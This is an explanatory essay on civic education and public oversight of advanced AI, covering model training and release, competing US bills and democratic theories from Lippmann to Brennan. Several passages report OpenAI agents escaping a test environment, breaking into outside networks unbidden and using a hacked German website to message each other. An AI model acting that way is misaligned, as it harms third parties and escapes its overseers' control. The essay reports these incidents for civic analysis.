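# Civic education and public oversight of advanced AI

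## What overseeing AI asks of citizens

Public oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the power of citizens to learn what AI systems and their makers do, to question it, and to change it through votes, law, courts or public bodies. Civic education prepares people, in school or outside it, to take part in governing themselves. A few companies now build general-purpose systems that work at or beyond expert level in many fields, and most people who live with these systems cannot check their work. This is a practical problem for both public oversight and civic education. "Advanced AI" here means these systems and their expected successors.

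As of December 2026, the strongest models write and run software, do research-level mathematics and work as agents, planning and carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. They also speed up the building of their own successors. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reported an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the pace of improvement at the developer Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because models were speeding up the work.

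Schools and employers more often teach AI literacy: the knowledge, skills and attitudes that people need to understand, use and evaluate AI systems. It overlaps with civic education but doesn't replace it. An accountant may use a model all day, catch its mistakes and write excellent instructions for it without knowing which company trained it, what law applies to that company or where to send a complaint. Someone who never opens a chatbot may still know how to get a question about one onto a city council's agenda. *AI Civics*, from the research institute Data & Society, starts from this difference. The institute's programme treats AI as part of civic life, in which people have rights and can act together. It begins with libraries, where the institute wants people to learn how to influence local decisions about AI.

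### How a model reaches the public

A general-purpose model begins as a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. During pretraining, the network processes an enormous amount of text, code and images. At each step it assigns probabilities to what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. After trillions of steps, the network can continue almost any text plausibly, which requires a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning. Engineers do not write these abilities into the model and cannot simply identify them by inspecting the numbers afterwards, so developers find out what a new model can do largely by testing it.

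Further training turns this predictor of text into an assistant. People, and increasingly other models, rate competing answers, and the algorithm makes the model more likely to produce answers like the highly rated ones. When a task has a checkable result, such as a program that must run, success serves as the rating. Choices at this stage can have political effects. *AI and Democratic Citizenship* (Giovanola, 2026) points out that training on human ratings rewards answers that people find helpful over answers that correct them. A model may therefore confirm a user's premises on a contested question instead of testing them.

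Developers then measure the model's general ability on standard sets of problems and test for dangers: whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a network, whether it deceives its users, and whether it stays within the limits its operators set. Some let outside evaluators test the model too, usually on the developer's terms. Testers learn more from a model's success at a dangerous task than from its failure, which matters for any law that relies on these tests. A model that breaks into a network during a test can break into networks, but one that fails might have succeeded with better tools or more time.

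The release of an AI model can happen in stages. Staff normally use the model first. The company may then offer it to selected customers, put it in a public app, sell access to firms that build their own products on it, or publish its weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that others have already copied.

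When a developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. A citizen can learn from it which dangers the company looked for, what the testers found and why the company thought release acceptable. But the company chooses the tests and writes the report, which covers one model up to the day of publication. Problems that involve unreleased models or start after publication may become public some other way or not at all. In September 2026 Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked into a German website in May and used it as a message board for each other. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Later that month the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations told the Senate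 that neither the public nor lawmakers had any meaningful insight into what the models can do. Their complaint is fair in that outsiders can rarely tell what a company has left out, though it is too strong if it means that system cards contain nothing useful.

Some developers also publish a safety framework, a standing policy on which risks they will test for and how they will respond. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus, even among governments that disagree about much else, that regulation should require such frameworks.

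### Four roles, and two ways to oversee

People oversee AI in four roles, and the same person may hold all of them in one year. A user can compare products, report failures and stop paying, but sees only what the system puts on the screen. A voter helps choose who writes the law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from that month's midterm elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily with them. But a vote for a candidate covers everything on the platform, so an election result can't show whether voters prefer one AI bill to another.

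Unlike voters, members of a jury or a citizens' assembly have a defined question, evidence from both sides and time to discuss it. Organisers of an assembly choose residents by lottery to study an issue and make recommendations. These recommendations are normally advisory, whereas a jury's verdict binds the parties.

The fourth role is the person affected by a decision, who may never have used the system that informed it. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI already helps governments allocate resources and informs the decisions of courts and public agencies. A family that loses a benefit after an automated assessment knows something about the system that its makers may not. It may also have a right of appeal that ordinary users don't. But such people often lack an early say. Meg Young, who directs the programme at Data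 & Society, reports that schools and workplaces are introducing AI without consulting students, families or workers.

In any of these roles, a citizen may oversee AI directly by examining a system, questioning its operator or taking part in the decision, but citizens much more often rely on others to do it. Regulators can demand documents, and auditors can run tests inside a company. Courts can compel testimony in lawsuits such as the one eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Reporters can publish what a company would rather keep quiet, as Reuters did.

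Most oversight of advanced AI has to be delegated, because serious testing needs access and skills that few people have. Citizens then have to watch the overseers instead. Oversight can also be delegated through several layers. If a private auditor tests the model, an agency supervises the auditor, and Congress supervises the agency, then three intermediaries stand between voters and the evidence, and any of them could fail to pass on bad news.

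### Five tasks, and one bill

Overseeing AI asks citizens to do five things: notice when AI is in use, ask who controls it, judge claims about it, choose between policies, and check what happened afterwards. One policy for citizens to consider is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced on 3 December 2026. The accompanying news release, carried by Targeted News Service, promised "commonsense regulations" for the most advanced AI development. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. California voters won't vote on the bill themselves, but they can write to both their senators now and have a view on it when candidates seek their support in 2028.

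#### Noticing that AI is at work

Noticing where AI is used is harder than it sounds. The voter may think of AI as a chatbot, but the same few models also run under other brand names in customer service, office software and public agencies. AI in use inside the companies before release is even harder to notice. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, describes how OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation in July 2026 and broke into another organisation's network, though nobody had instructed them to. A rule that applied only at release would not have prevented that. A voter who knows this can ask Schiff's office what the bill requires before a model is released.

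#### Asking who controls it

Giovanola argues that AI's effects on democracy come from choices by identifiable developers, deployers and governments. In the case of MONITOR, the government's role is the surprising one. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the Trump administration already runs a de facto licensing system. An executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the Department of Commerce used a rarely invoked authority to issue a directive to Anthropic. The senators who signed the August letter criticised this step as part of an ad hoc and unpredictable approach. If this reading is right, voters are choosing between approval on terms that officials improvise and approval on terms that Congress has written down, rather than between government approval and a free market.

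Citizens also have reason to ask who controls the proposals for regulating AI. Anthropic circulated its own draft federal bill to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than a rival bill already before the House. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes much AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's Greg Brockman, while funds that favour stricter rules became a major force during the 2026 campaign, as Hashim and Irwin reported. Money on both sides doesn't make either side wrong, but it gives voters a reason to look for somebody who has no stake.

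#### Judging claims about it

The arguments over MONITOR will contain different kinds of claims, and it helps to sort them before weighing them. Representative Sara Jacobs, who sponsors a rival bill, said that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). This is a claim about events, and voters can find other accounts of them in the senators' letter and in the press.

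Claims about the future are harder to judge. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, describe fears that AI will soon reach recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can train a more powerful successor by itself. They report that some people expect this as early as the summer of 2027. No document can settle whether that forecast is right, so voters have to judge the forecasters by what they have got right before, what they stand to gain, and how far other informed people agree with them. Legislators are in much the same position. Schiff (2026) writes in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that after four years of learning from researchers and companies, he is still "far from an expert".

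#### Choosing between policies

A voter who asks only whether MONITOR is a good bill has skipped a step, because it has competitors.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Require approval before release; independent organisations verify the models |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Trahan | Rely on independent verification as well, but set no binding federal safety standards |
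| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use; set binding standards; make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Hawley, Blumenthal | Make developers above a threshold of computing power submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before they go on the market |
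| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | Make developers keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems |
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders, Casar | Permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence |

None of these proposals is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that the MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills would all create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place. They rank the SAFE AI Act as the strongest, partly because it would let the government limit how fast a company's models become more capable. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* covers the Hawley-Blumenthal plan. *Reps Lieu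 and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the shutdown requirement, and *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes the proposed ban.

The choice between MONITOR and SAFE depends largely on who should do the testing. Private verifiers could add staff and expertise that an agency lacks, but the industry would have to grow almost from nothing, and a verifier that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), examined an earlier proposal for pre-release checks and noted that, with only about five leading developers, government testing might be both faster and more independent. It also noted that the requirement would be only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre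 for AI standards and testing, which is true of every bill of this type. An agency with too few testers must either delay every release or approve models without adequate testing.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures, however, would take 18 months to come into effect, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once. There is also a case against all of these bills, because any approval step takes time and large companies can withstand delay more easily than small ones. The senators who wrote in August worried that unpredictable federal decisions would push customers towards Chinese models with downloadable weights. A clear statute might make those decisions more predictable, but it would not remove the delay, and a voter who thinks the dangers are remote could reasonably decide that the delay isn't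 worth it.

#### Checking what happened afterwards

Citizens can begin checking on MONITOR within weeks. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Schiff will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will hold both chambers. Irwin and colleagues expect voters in 2028 to judge whether politicians managed to do anything about AI.

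Even if MONITOR passed, much would depend on how it was carried out. California passed SB 53, its transparency law for developers of the most advanced models, in 2025. More than a year later, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still treated the state's choices about how to carry out the law as consequential well beyond California. For MONITOR, the voter would want to know how many models the regulator had reviewed, how long each review took, and whether incidents that reporters uncovered had already appeared in official reports. The number of refusals would be hard to interpret. If the regulator has never refused a model, its reviews may be a formality, or developers may be fixing problems before they apply. The voter could tell which only if someone published what the testers found and what the developers changed as a result.

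## Deciding what the education is for: democratic theories since Dewey

A teacher with thirty lessons can't prepare students equally well for all five tasks of overseeing AI. A course on checking how regulators behave needs different lessons from one in which students campaign for a new rule. Choosing between them means deciding what part ordinary citizens should play in governing, and political theorists have disagreed about that for a century. Walter Lippmann, John Dewey, Amy Gutmann, Paulo Freire and Danielle Allen each gave an answer that a school could act on. Their main books on democracy and education don't discuss AI, so anyone who bases an AI course on them has to extend their arguments.

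### Lippmann: judging insiders from outside

Lippmann was an American journalist who came to doubt that newspapers could show voters the world they were voting on. His *Public Opinion* (1922) opens with a chapter on the gap between that world and people's mental pictures of it, in which he remarks that the public usually knows great men only through "a fictitious personality". Much the same is true of an AI model that people know from advertisements, films and a chat window.

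Lippmann (1925) was not impressed by what schools were doing about this gap. In *The Phantom Public*, he describes reading the new civics textbooks. One of them ran to 500 pages and listed twelve sub-problems in its eleven pages on cities, but gave no hint of how someone with a job and children could keep up with them all. Lippmann spent most of his time watching public business and said that he couldn't do it either. He also thought that schools which taught solutions to current problems would always be behind, because problems change faster than teachers can understand them, and much faster than they can teach them to children. Knowing the problems of 1925 would not equip a student for those of 1935, and with AI the same would be true after only two years.

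Lippmann's alternative depends on people's position rather than their intelligence. An insider is someone in a position to understand a matter and act on it, and everyone else is an outsider to that matter. The same person can be an insider on one matter and an outsider on another. A surgeon, for example, is an outsider to AI regulation. Outsiders can't judge the merits of a dispute and can only support one of the insiders, so they need rough signs of which insider is following a settled rule and which is simply getting his own way. Lippmann proposed several, and he thought civic education should train the public to use them.

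| Sign | What the outsider looks for | A use of it on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Who has a private stake? Opponents tend to expose one another | Read what rival companies and campaign funds say about each other's bills |
| Assent | Did the people who must live under the rule accept it, through spokesmen who can commit them? | Find out whether teachers' and parents' representatives agreed before a school adopted a model |
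| Conformity | Do people break the rule often? | Count how many developers miss a reporting deadline |
| Inquiry | Which side is least willing to submit its whole claim to inquiry and abide by the result? | Compare the tests that each developer lets outsiders run and publish |
| Form of a new rule | Does it provide for settling its own meaning, for amendment by consent, and for due notice of changes? | Look in a bill for who decides which models count as advanced |

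Lippmann thought the test of inquiry was the most generally useful one, but he acknowledged that it doesn't help bystanders choose between sides that all submit to inquiry, and that a sincere party may still have a bad plan. Where no test applied, he wanted bystanders to stay neutral.

A school that followed him would teach a great deal about conduct and little about neural networks. Students might study the case of OpenAI's agents, which hacked a German website in May 2026, and work out when the company knew, when the public found out, and who had resisted telling them. They could do this without understanding how the agents worked, and the skill would still be useful when the next model behaved differently.

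Lippmann's public gets involved late. He compared it to an audience that arrives in the middle of the third act, and he accepted that it won't challenge even absolute power as long as no crisis breaks out. That may be tolerable with a railway strike, which everybody notices and which ends in some settlement. It is less tolerable if the first visible crisis with advanced AI can't be undone. Lippmann could reply that he never relied on the public for early warning. Schudson (2008), in *The “Lippmann-Dewey Debate” and the Invention of Walter Lippmann as an Anti-Democrat*, points to the chapter of *Public Opinion* that praises bodies such as the Census Bureau and the Geological Survey for reporting to officials on what they can't see for themselves. For AI, that would mean bodies such as CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. This defence is fair to Lippmann, but it leaves citizens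 relying on a centre of uncertain capacity and a regulator that Congress has not yet created.

### Dewey: learning democracy by practising it

In "The Democratic Conception in Education", a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), the American philosopher John Dewey argued that democracy is "primarily a mode of associated living", in which people constantly have to take account of what others are doing. He therefore thought it superficial to explain democracy's devotion to schools, as people usually did, by voters' need for education to choose well. When a democratic society changes quickly, he argued, its members need initiative and adaptability. Otherwise, changes whose connections they can't see will overwhelm them, and a few people will collect the benefits.

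Dewey (1927), in *The Public and Its Problems*, asks how a public comes to exist. A conversation is private if it affects only the two people having it. If they are merchants planning to monopolise a market, it becomes a public matter because it affects people who took no part. A public consists of everyone affected by such indirect consequences so seriously that the consequences need to be managed systematically. In Dewey's example of the blood feud, injury and revenge began as private business, but relatives joined in and quarrels lasted for generations, until the wider circle of people who suffered from them set up ways to end them. On this definition, when a landlord buys a model that screens tenants, the applicants it turns away belong to a public, whether or not they know it, even though the purchase looks like a private deal.

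Dewey thought that modern industry had spread its consequences so widely that the people who suffered them couldn't find one another. For example, American farmers, urged on by politicians, had borrowed to expand during the First World War. When peace came, impoverished countries could no longer afford their crops, but the farmers still had their mortgages. Dewey wrote that they had no more control over these events than over the climate. People have to perceive what is affecting them before they can organise to control it, and education can help them perceive it.

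Experts can't perceive citizens' problems for them. In Dewey's image, the wearer of a shoe knows where it pinches, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to fix it. Experts who never hear from the public become a class with private interests and lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve. Citizens don't have to carry out investigations themselves, but they must be able to judge what other people's findings mean for common concerns. Dewey thought critics underestimated how many people could do this. Most had never had the facts, and a society's tools and language carry knowledge that individuals don't have to rediscover, which is why a mechanic can talk about amperes and Newton could not.

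A Deweyan course would begin with a system that already affects the class, such as software that flags essays as machine-written. Students would identify the people it affects, interview them, get technical help with the error rates, propose a change to the school's policy and see what happened. Dewey wanted people to treat policies as working hypotheses and revise them based on the results. The class would learn how a language model works only when the inquiry required it.

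Dewey's point that the wearer knows best where the shoe pinches is a weaker guide to AI than it looks, because people can't always tell when an AI system has harmed them. An applicant whom a model screened out may get the same polite letter as any other rejected applicant, and complaints about a catastrophe may come too late. Dewey didn't rely on complaints alone, though. He said that nobody could tell how well the public might judge until inquiry and publicity had replaced secrecy and propaganda. This answers the objection, but it makes his public depend on disclosure laws about as heavily as Lippmann's depends on regulators.

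Levine, in *democracy as education, education for democracy*, finds a different gap. People in Dewey's good society care about the whole range of one another's interests. Levine, who values the theory as an inspiration for experiments in public deliberation, calls this a strong moral commitment of the sort associated with Kant. It doesn't follow from the idea of learning together, and Dewey elsewhere rejects abstract principles like it. A teacher could soon run into this problem. Suppose the class investigates the essay software thoroughly, finds that most of the false accusations fall on three students who are still learning English, and votes to keep it because everyone else is fine. The students can't learn from the method of inquiry alone that they have gone wrong. The teacher also needs a principle of equal concern, and should admit to teaching one.

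### How far the two disagree

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy* describes Dewey's *The Public and Its Problems* as a defence of participatory ideals against sceptics such as Lippmann. Many writers go further and describe a Lippmann-Dewey debate, in which Lippmann sided with experts and Dewey with the people. Schudson argues that no such debate took place. Dewey reviewed both of Lippmann's books favourably in *The New Republic*, then gave the lectures that became *The Public and Its Problems*, and Lippmann never replied. Schudson attributes the idea of a debate to scholars of the 1980s and 1990s, above all the media theorist James Carey. Dewey acknowledged in a footnote that his entire discussion drew on Lippmann's ideas, even where his conclusions differed.

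Schudson makes the stronger case in this argument, but he misreads one passage. Lippmann calls outsiders "necessarily ignorant, usually irrelevant and often meddlesome" in his own voice, just after rejecting other critics' belief in a naturally superior few. Schudson says Lippmann was only reporting those critics' views. Lippmann meant that everyone is ignorant outside their own work, which is harsh but not aristocratic. Neither man proposed giving knowledgeable people more votes, as some critics of voter ignorance have.

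Lippmann and Dewey both thought that nobody can master every public question, that experts should establish facts and leave policy to others, and that schools should form habits of judgement instead of teaching answers to current problems. They disagreed about who should receive the experts' findings. Lippmann wanted them to go to officials, whereas Dewey wanted them published and discussed. In AI policy, this is the difference between a confidential test report to a regulator and a public system card. Dewey's approach requires much more teaching, because students must be able to read the card, or at least ask somebody a sensible question about it, whereas under Lippmann's they need to know whether the regulator got the report and acted on it.

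### Gutmann: who may decide what children learn

Neither man said much about who should choose the curriculum, which is the central question of the political theorist Amy Gutmann's *Democratic Education* (1987). Plato gave authority over education to the state. Others have given it to parents, and some liberals have given it to professional educators who would keep every child's options open. Gutmann argues that none of them has a right to sole authority, and she divides it among all three. Her ideal is "conscious social reproduction", in which citizens knowingly work together to shape the education that will form the next generation of citizens.

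A democratic majority may therefore decide what schools teach, even unwisely, as long as it respects two limits. The principle of non-repression forbids the state, and any group within it, to use schooling to stifle rational discussion of rival ideas of the good life and the good society. The principle of non-discrimination forbids schools to exclude any educable child from an education good enough for taking part in democratic politics. So a state could require a unit on how AI helps local industry, but it could not forbid teachers to discuss the case for banning superintelligence, nor could it require them to present a ban as the only reasonable position. A district would violate non-discrimination if it taught students in advanced classes to question AI systems and everyone else only to operate them.

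These limits are Gutmann's answer to an old charge that a state which runs schools will teach obedience. John Stuart Mill made it in *On Liberty* (1859), warning that state education would mould people to be alike in whatever way suited the dominant power. Governments today have a stake in AI. Data & Society's *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* (2026) quotes President Trump's executive order on AI education, which calls for young people to learn to "use and create" the technology so that the United States keeps its lead. That aim is not sinister, but students who learned only to use and create AI would not learn that a community may also decline it.

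Dewey observed that followers of Lenin and Mussolini and captains of industry all tried to form young people's dispositions to fit a goal fixed in advance. He saw the danger in this and proposed giving up fixed goals altogether. Gutmann relies more on institutions. If parents, elected boards and teachers each hold some authority, each can resist the others, and her principle of non-repression gives anyone who objects a basis for doing so. Her answer is more practical, but someone has to enforce the principle, and a board that breaks it may also be the body that hears the complaint.

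Religious families raise a harder problem for Gutmann. In *Mozert v. Hawkins County* (1987), fundamentalist Christian parents in Tennessee objected to schoolbooks that exposed their children to views they considered false, and a federal appeals court sided with the school board. The political theorist William Galston has argued that a liberal state should not make children sceptical of their parents' way of life. Gutmann replies that students need much the same skills to weigh political claims as to weigh ways of life, so a school can't teach one without the other. AI allows a partial compromise, since a school could excuse a child from talking to a chatbot while still requiring the child to learn how the law treats the company behind it.

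### Freire: asking whom the system serves

Gutmann assumes that the parties who share authority can all make themselves heard. Paulo Freire, a Brazilian educator, worked with adults who couldn't. He taught poor labourers to read until the military seized power in 1964, jailed him and drove him into exile. In *Pedagogy of the Oppressed* (1970 in English), he attacked what he called the banking model of education, in which a teacher deposits facts and students store them. In his "problem-posing" method, a group starts with a picture or a word from the learners' lives, such as "brick", and learns to read while discussing who builds houses, who lives in them and why. Freire wanted learners to discover that arrangements they had thought natural resulted from human choices, and that they could help change them.

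An AI lesson in this spirit might start with a photograph of a warehouse worker's scanner, which sets the pace of work, and ask who chose the target and who keeps the money that the faster pace brings in. Freire's followers would also ask such questions about AI literacy itself. Data & Society describes a study by its researcher Anuli Akanegbu of how government and industry talk about AI skills in Atlanta. Akanegbu found that they fail to say what AI literacy is, and she calls this "strategic abstraction", a deliberate vagueness that shifts the blame for joblessness onto a mainly Black workforce. That effect is plausible, but the intention is harder to establish, because officials may also be vague when nobody knows which skills will still be worth having in three years.

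Freire's critics argue that his own approach can teach obedience. A teacher who has already decided who the oppressors are may produce students who repeat the teacher's politics, as in the banking model Freire rejected. Freire thought neutrality impossible, since a teacher who keeps quiet about power helps whoever holds it. But in *Pedagogy of Hope* (1992) he also insisted that teachers who defend a view must tell students about other views, including opposing ones. It is easy enough to check whether a particular teacher does this. For example, a student who concludes, with good evidence, that the scanner makes the warehouse safer should be able to get top marks.

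### Allen and AI Civics: being ready to take part

Students may understand whom a system serves and still not know which meeting to attend. In *Education and Equality* (2016), Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, argues that schools owe students "participatory readiness". This includes verbal empowerment (the ability to interpret a situation and persuade others about it), knowledge of how democratic institutions and groups work, and a grasp of effective strategies and tactics. Allen recognises several kinds of civic work. Some citizens deliberate impartially about a shared problem, others fight openly and fairly for their own side, and a few try to change what a society values. Schools that teach only impartial deliberation don't prepare students for the other kinds.

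Her AI course would have students read a bill, find the committee that controls it and write testimony. They would learn when a request for public records does more good than a petition, and how arguing before a council differs from deliberating in a citizens' assembly.

Allen supports her case for the humanities partly with evidence that students of verbal subjects participate more in politics later. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people who already like politics may choose those subjects. Another objection is that being ready to participate doesn't give anyone a say in decisions. Allen answers that political equality comes before many other kinds, because people who can use political institutions can change the economic rules that keep them out. That seems right for rules that some institution is open to changing, but less convincing where a company can act before any institution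 can influence the decision.

The clearest current example of this participatory aim is AI Civics, which Data & Society launched in February 2026. It grew partly out of a series of public events with the New York Public Library the previous autumn. People there, including some who used AI every day, said it made them anxious, and many wanted to know how they could act together. Through 2029, the institute plans to write curricula with partners for particular places. It hopes to work with library systems on how local government uses AI, and with parents and students on school policies and purchasing. It will also train trainers, hold free webinars and publish the materials for others to reuse. The first partner, according to Data & Society, is the Digital Public Library of America. Humanity AI, a coalition of philanthropic funders, provides the money.

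The programme has little evidence behind it so far. People who choose to attend library events about AI are not a representative sample of the public, and the launch essay describes plans, not results. The programme's local focus is a strength, since residents can influence a data centre's permit or a school's contract, and Dewey also thought that democracy had to begin in the neighbourhood. But a few companies and the federal government decide how to train and release the most capable models, and experience with local permits may or may not help people influence those decisions. The programme also takes a side, because it aims to build "democratic power" over the institutions that develop and deploy AI. A library partner may be comfortable with that, but a public school that adopted the material would have to leave students free to conclude that their city should buy an AI system.

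### A school district buys an AI tutor

Suppose a school district plans to buy an AI tutor that talks students through mathematics, adapts exercises to their mistakes and reports their progress to teachers. Boyte and Ström (2020), in *Agency in an AI Avalanche*, give reasons for suspicion. They mention DreamBox, a mathematics program that processed up to 50,000 data points per student per hour, and complain that such software pursues measurable growth on tests, a goal that nobody has discussed. They accept that the software helps teachers spot gaps in understanding. Their picture of sterile drill is out of date, because their examples predate tutors that can hold an open-ended conversation, but their question about who chose the goal still applies.

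In a class that follows Lippmann, students read the vendor's bid, the teachers' union's statement and the school board's minutes to work out who has a stake, but they never assess the tutor itself. They check whether the vendor agreed to an independent trial and to publication of the results, whatever they were. They also check whether the contract specifies how to settle disputes and how much notice either side must give before changing the terms. Finally, they decide whether the board's majority has earned support at the next election.

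In a class on Dewey's model, students use the tutor and study how it affects people. They record where it confuses them and look for people who are affected by the contract but did not sign it, such as a classroom assistant whose hours the tutor may replace. Then they take their findings to the staff who run the system, propose a one-term trial of a change, and return at the end of the term to see whether it worked.

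For Gutmann, the purchase raises a question of authority. Students find out what the board may decide alone and where parents and teachers have a say. They also compare schools. If poorer schools would get the tutor instead of a mathematics teacher while richer schools got both, the class has to consider whether every child would still receive an education adequate for citizenship. Boyte and Ström describe an extreme case, Bridge International Academies, a for-profit company operating in Africa. Its classroom staff usually have no professional training and read out scripts written by former charter-school teachers from the Boston area.

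A Freirean teacher would begin by asking why the district needs an AI tutor at all. Perhaps the district can't fill its teaching posts at the salaries it offers. Students could use its published budget to calculate how many teachers the tutor's contract would pay for. They could check their arithmetic with the tutor, and would notice as they did so whether they ever get to set the problem themselves.

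A lesson based on Allen's theory starts from the date of the board's vote. Students read the contract, decide what they want and choose whether to seek common ground or fight for one side. They recruit allies among the parents, and each writes two minutes of testimony. The teacher marks how well they argue, whichever side they take, and the students then speak at the meeting.

A teacher could combine several of these lessons, since the documents that Lippmann's students collect would make excellent material for Allen's testimony. In every version, though, the district that wants the tutor also employs the teacher, and its board could stop the unit as soon as students found something embarrassing. Before the unit begins, anyone planning it should therefore settle Gutmann's question and get the board's written agreement that students may criticise the purchase.

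## Whether citizens can know enough to judge

Every version of the lesson on the AI tutor relies on two assumptions that sceptics about democracy doubt. The first is that ordinary people can learn enough to judge the purchase, or at least the people behind it. The second is that they will keep making the effort once nobody is marking their work.

### Why ignorance can be rational

The American economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known reason for doubt in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Someone who studies an issue in order to vote better gains from it only if that one vote decides the outcome. The expected gain from studying is therefore

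p × B − C

where p is the chance of deciding the outcome, B is what the better outcome is worth to the voter, and C is the cost of learning which outcome is better.

Suppose a voter would be $10,000 better off under the presidential candidate with the better AI policy. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that the average American had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 election. At those odds, the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is a sixtieth of a cent, while ten hours of reading costs $200 if the voter's time is worth $20 an hour. The odds are better in local elections, but usually not by enough to justify the reading. A voter with a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding a school board race and $500 at stake should spend at most 50 cents' worth of time studying the candidates.

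The calculation changes if voters care about other people. If the better president would be worth $1,000 to each of 340 million Americans, p × B rises to about $5,700. Even if ten hours of study had only a one in ten chance of correcting a mistaken vote, they would be worth about $570. Some people also study politics because they enjoy it, though that gives them no particular reason to get things right. p is also much larger in a small group. On a committee of nine, if each of the other eight members is equally likely to vote either way, the ninth breaks a tie 27% of the time.

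### What more schooling changed

Schools could get around Downs's problem by making people learn before they can vote, but longer schooling does not seem to have made Americans better informed about politics. In *What Americans Know About Politics and Why It Matters*, Delli Carpini and Keeter (1996) concluded that citizens were about as well informed as they had been half a century earlier. They collected more than 2,000 factual questions from past surveys. According to *An Overview of the State of Citizens' Knowledge About Politics* (Delli Carpini, 2005), only four in ten of these questions were answered correctly by a majority of respondents. On a separate 50-question quiz, the average score was about half. The best-informed 30% got more than seven in ten right, and the worst-informed 30% got one in four.

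For a smaller study, *Stability and Change in the U.S. Public's Knowledge of Politics* (1991), Delli Carpini and Keeter surveyed 610 adults in 1989 using 14 questions that Gallup had asked between 1945 and 1957. Scores rose by 4 to 15 points on eight questions, fell by 5 to 10 points on three, and barely moved on the other three. But among people with the same amount of schooling, scores fell on most of the questions. Schools may have come to teach less about politics. Or a diploma may have mainly identified people who would have followed politics anyway, and become a less reliable sign of this once most people had one. If the second explanation is right, keeping everyone in school longer would do little to raise political knowledge.

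Better access to news didn't help much either. Pew Research Center's *Public Knowledge of Current Affairs Little Changed by News and Information Revolutions* (2007) compared public knowledge in 2007 with that in 1989, before most people had cable news or the internet. The share who could name their state's governor fell from three in four to two in three, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans’ Knowledge of Civics Increases, Annenberg Survey Finds* reported that the share of Americans who could name all three branches of government rose from 65% in 2024 to 70% in 2025. In 2026, the center found that a third could not name all three.

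People can learn more than these scores suggest. Delli Carpini cites a comparison in which Americans got fewer than 3 of 10 questions about Congress right, while Canadians averaged 9.8 out of 11 on their own parliament. The questions differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Science also offers a more hopeful precedent. The political scientist Jon Miller measured civic scientific literacy, which he defined as understanding basic concepts, such as DNA and radiation, well enough to follow the science section of a serious newspaper. The share of American adults who met this standard rose from about 10% in the late 1980s to 28% by 2008, though most still fell short. The number of college science courses a person had taken was one of the strongest predictors, and Miller credited American colleges' unusual practice of requiring science from students in every subject. People who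 took more science courses may have been more interested in science to begin with, but the rise suggests that compulsory courses can teach adults something lasting.

### Brennan: more power for the knowledgeable

The philosopher Jason Brennan concludes from voters' ignorance that they should not all have equal power. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he begins with a jury that convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence. The defendant has good reason to reject the verdict, he argues, because people who impose a high-stakes decision by force owe it to those affected to decide competently and in good faith. Elections also impose high-stakes decisions by force, so Brennan applies the same principle to voters. In his view, most of them fail to meet it, because some know and care little about politics, while others follow it like fans of a team and explain away evidence against their side.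 Brennan values voting only for its results, and would replace it if something else worked better.

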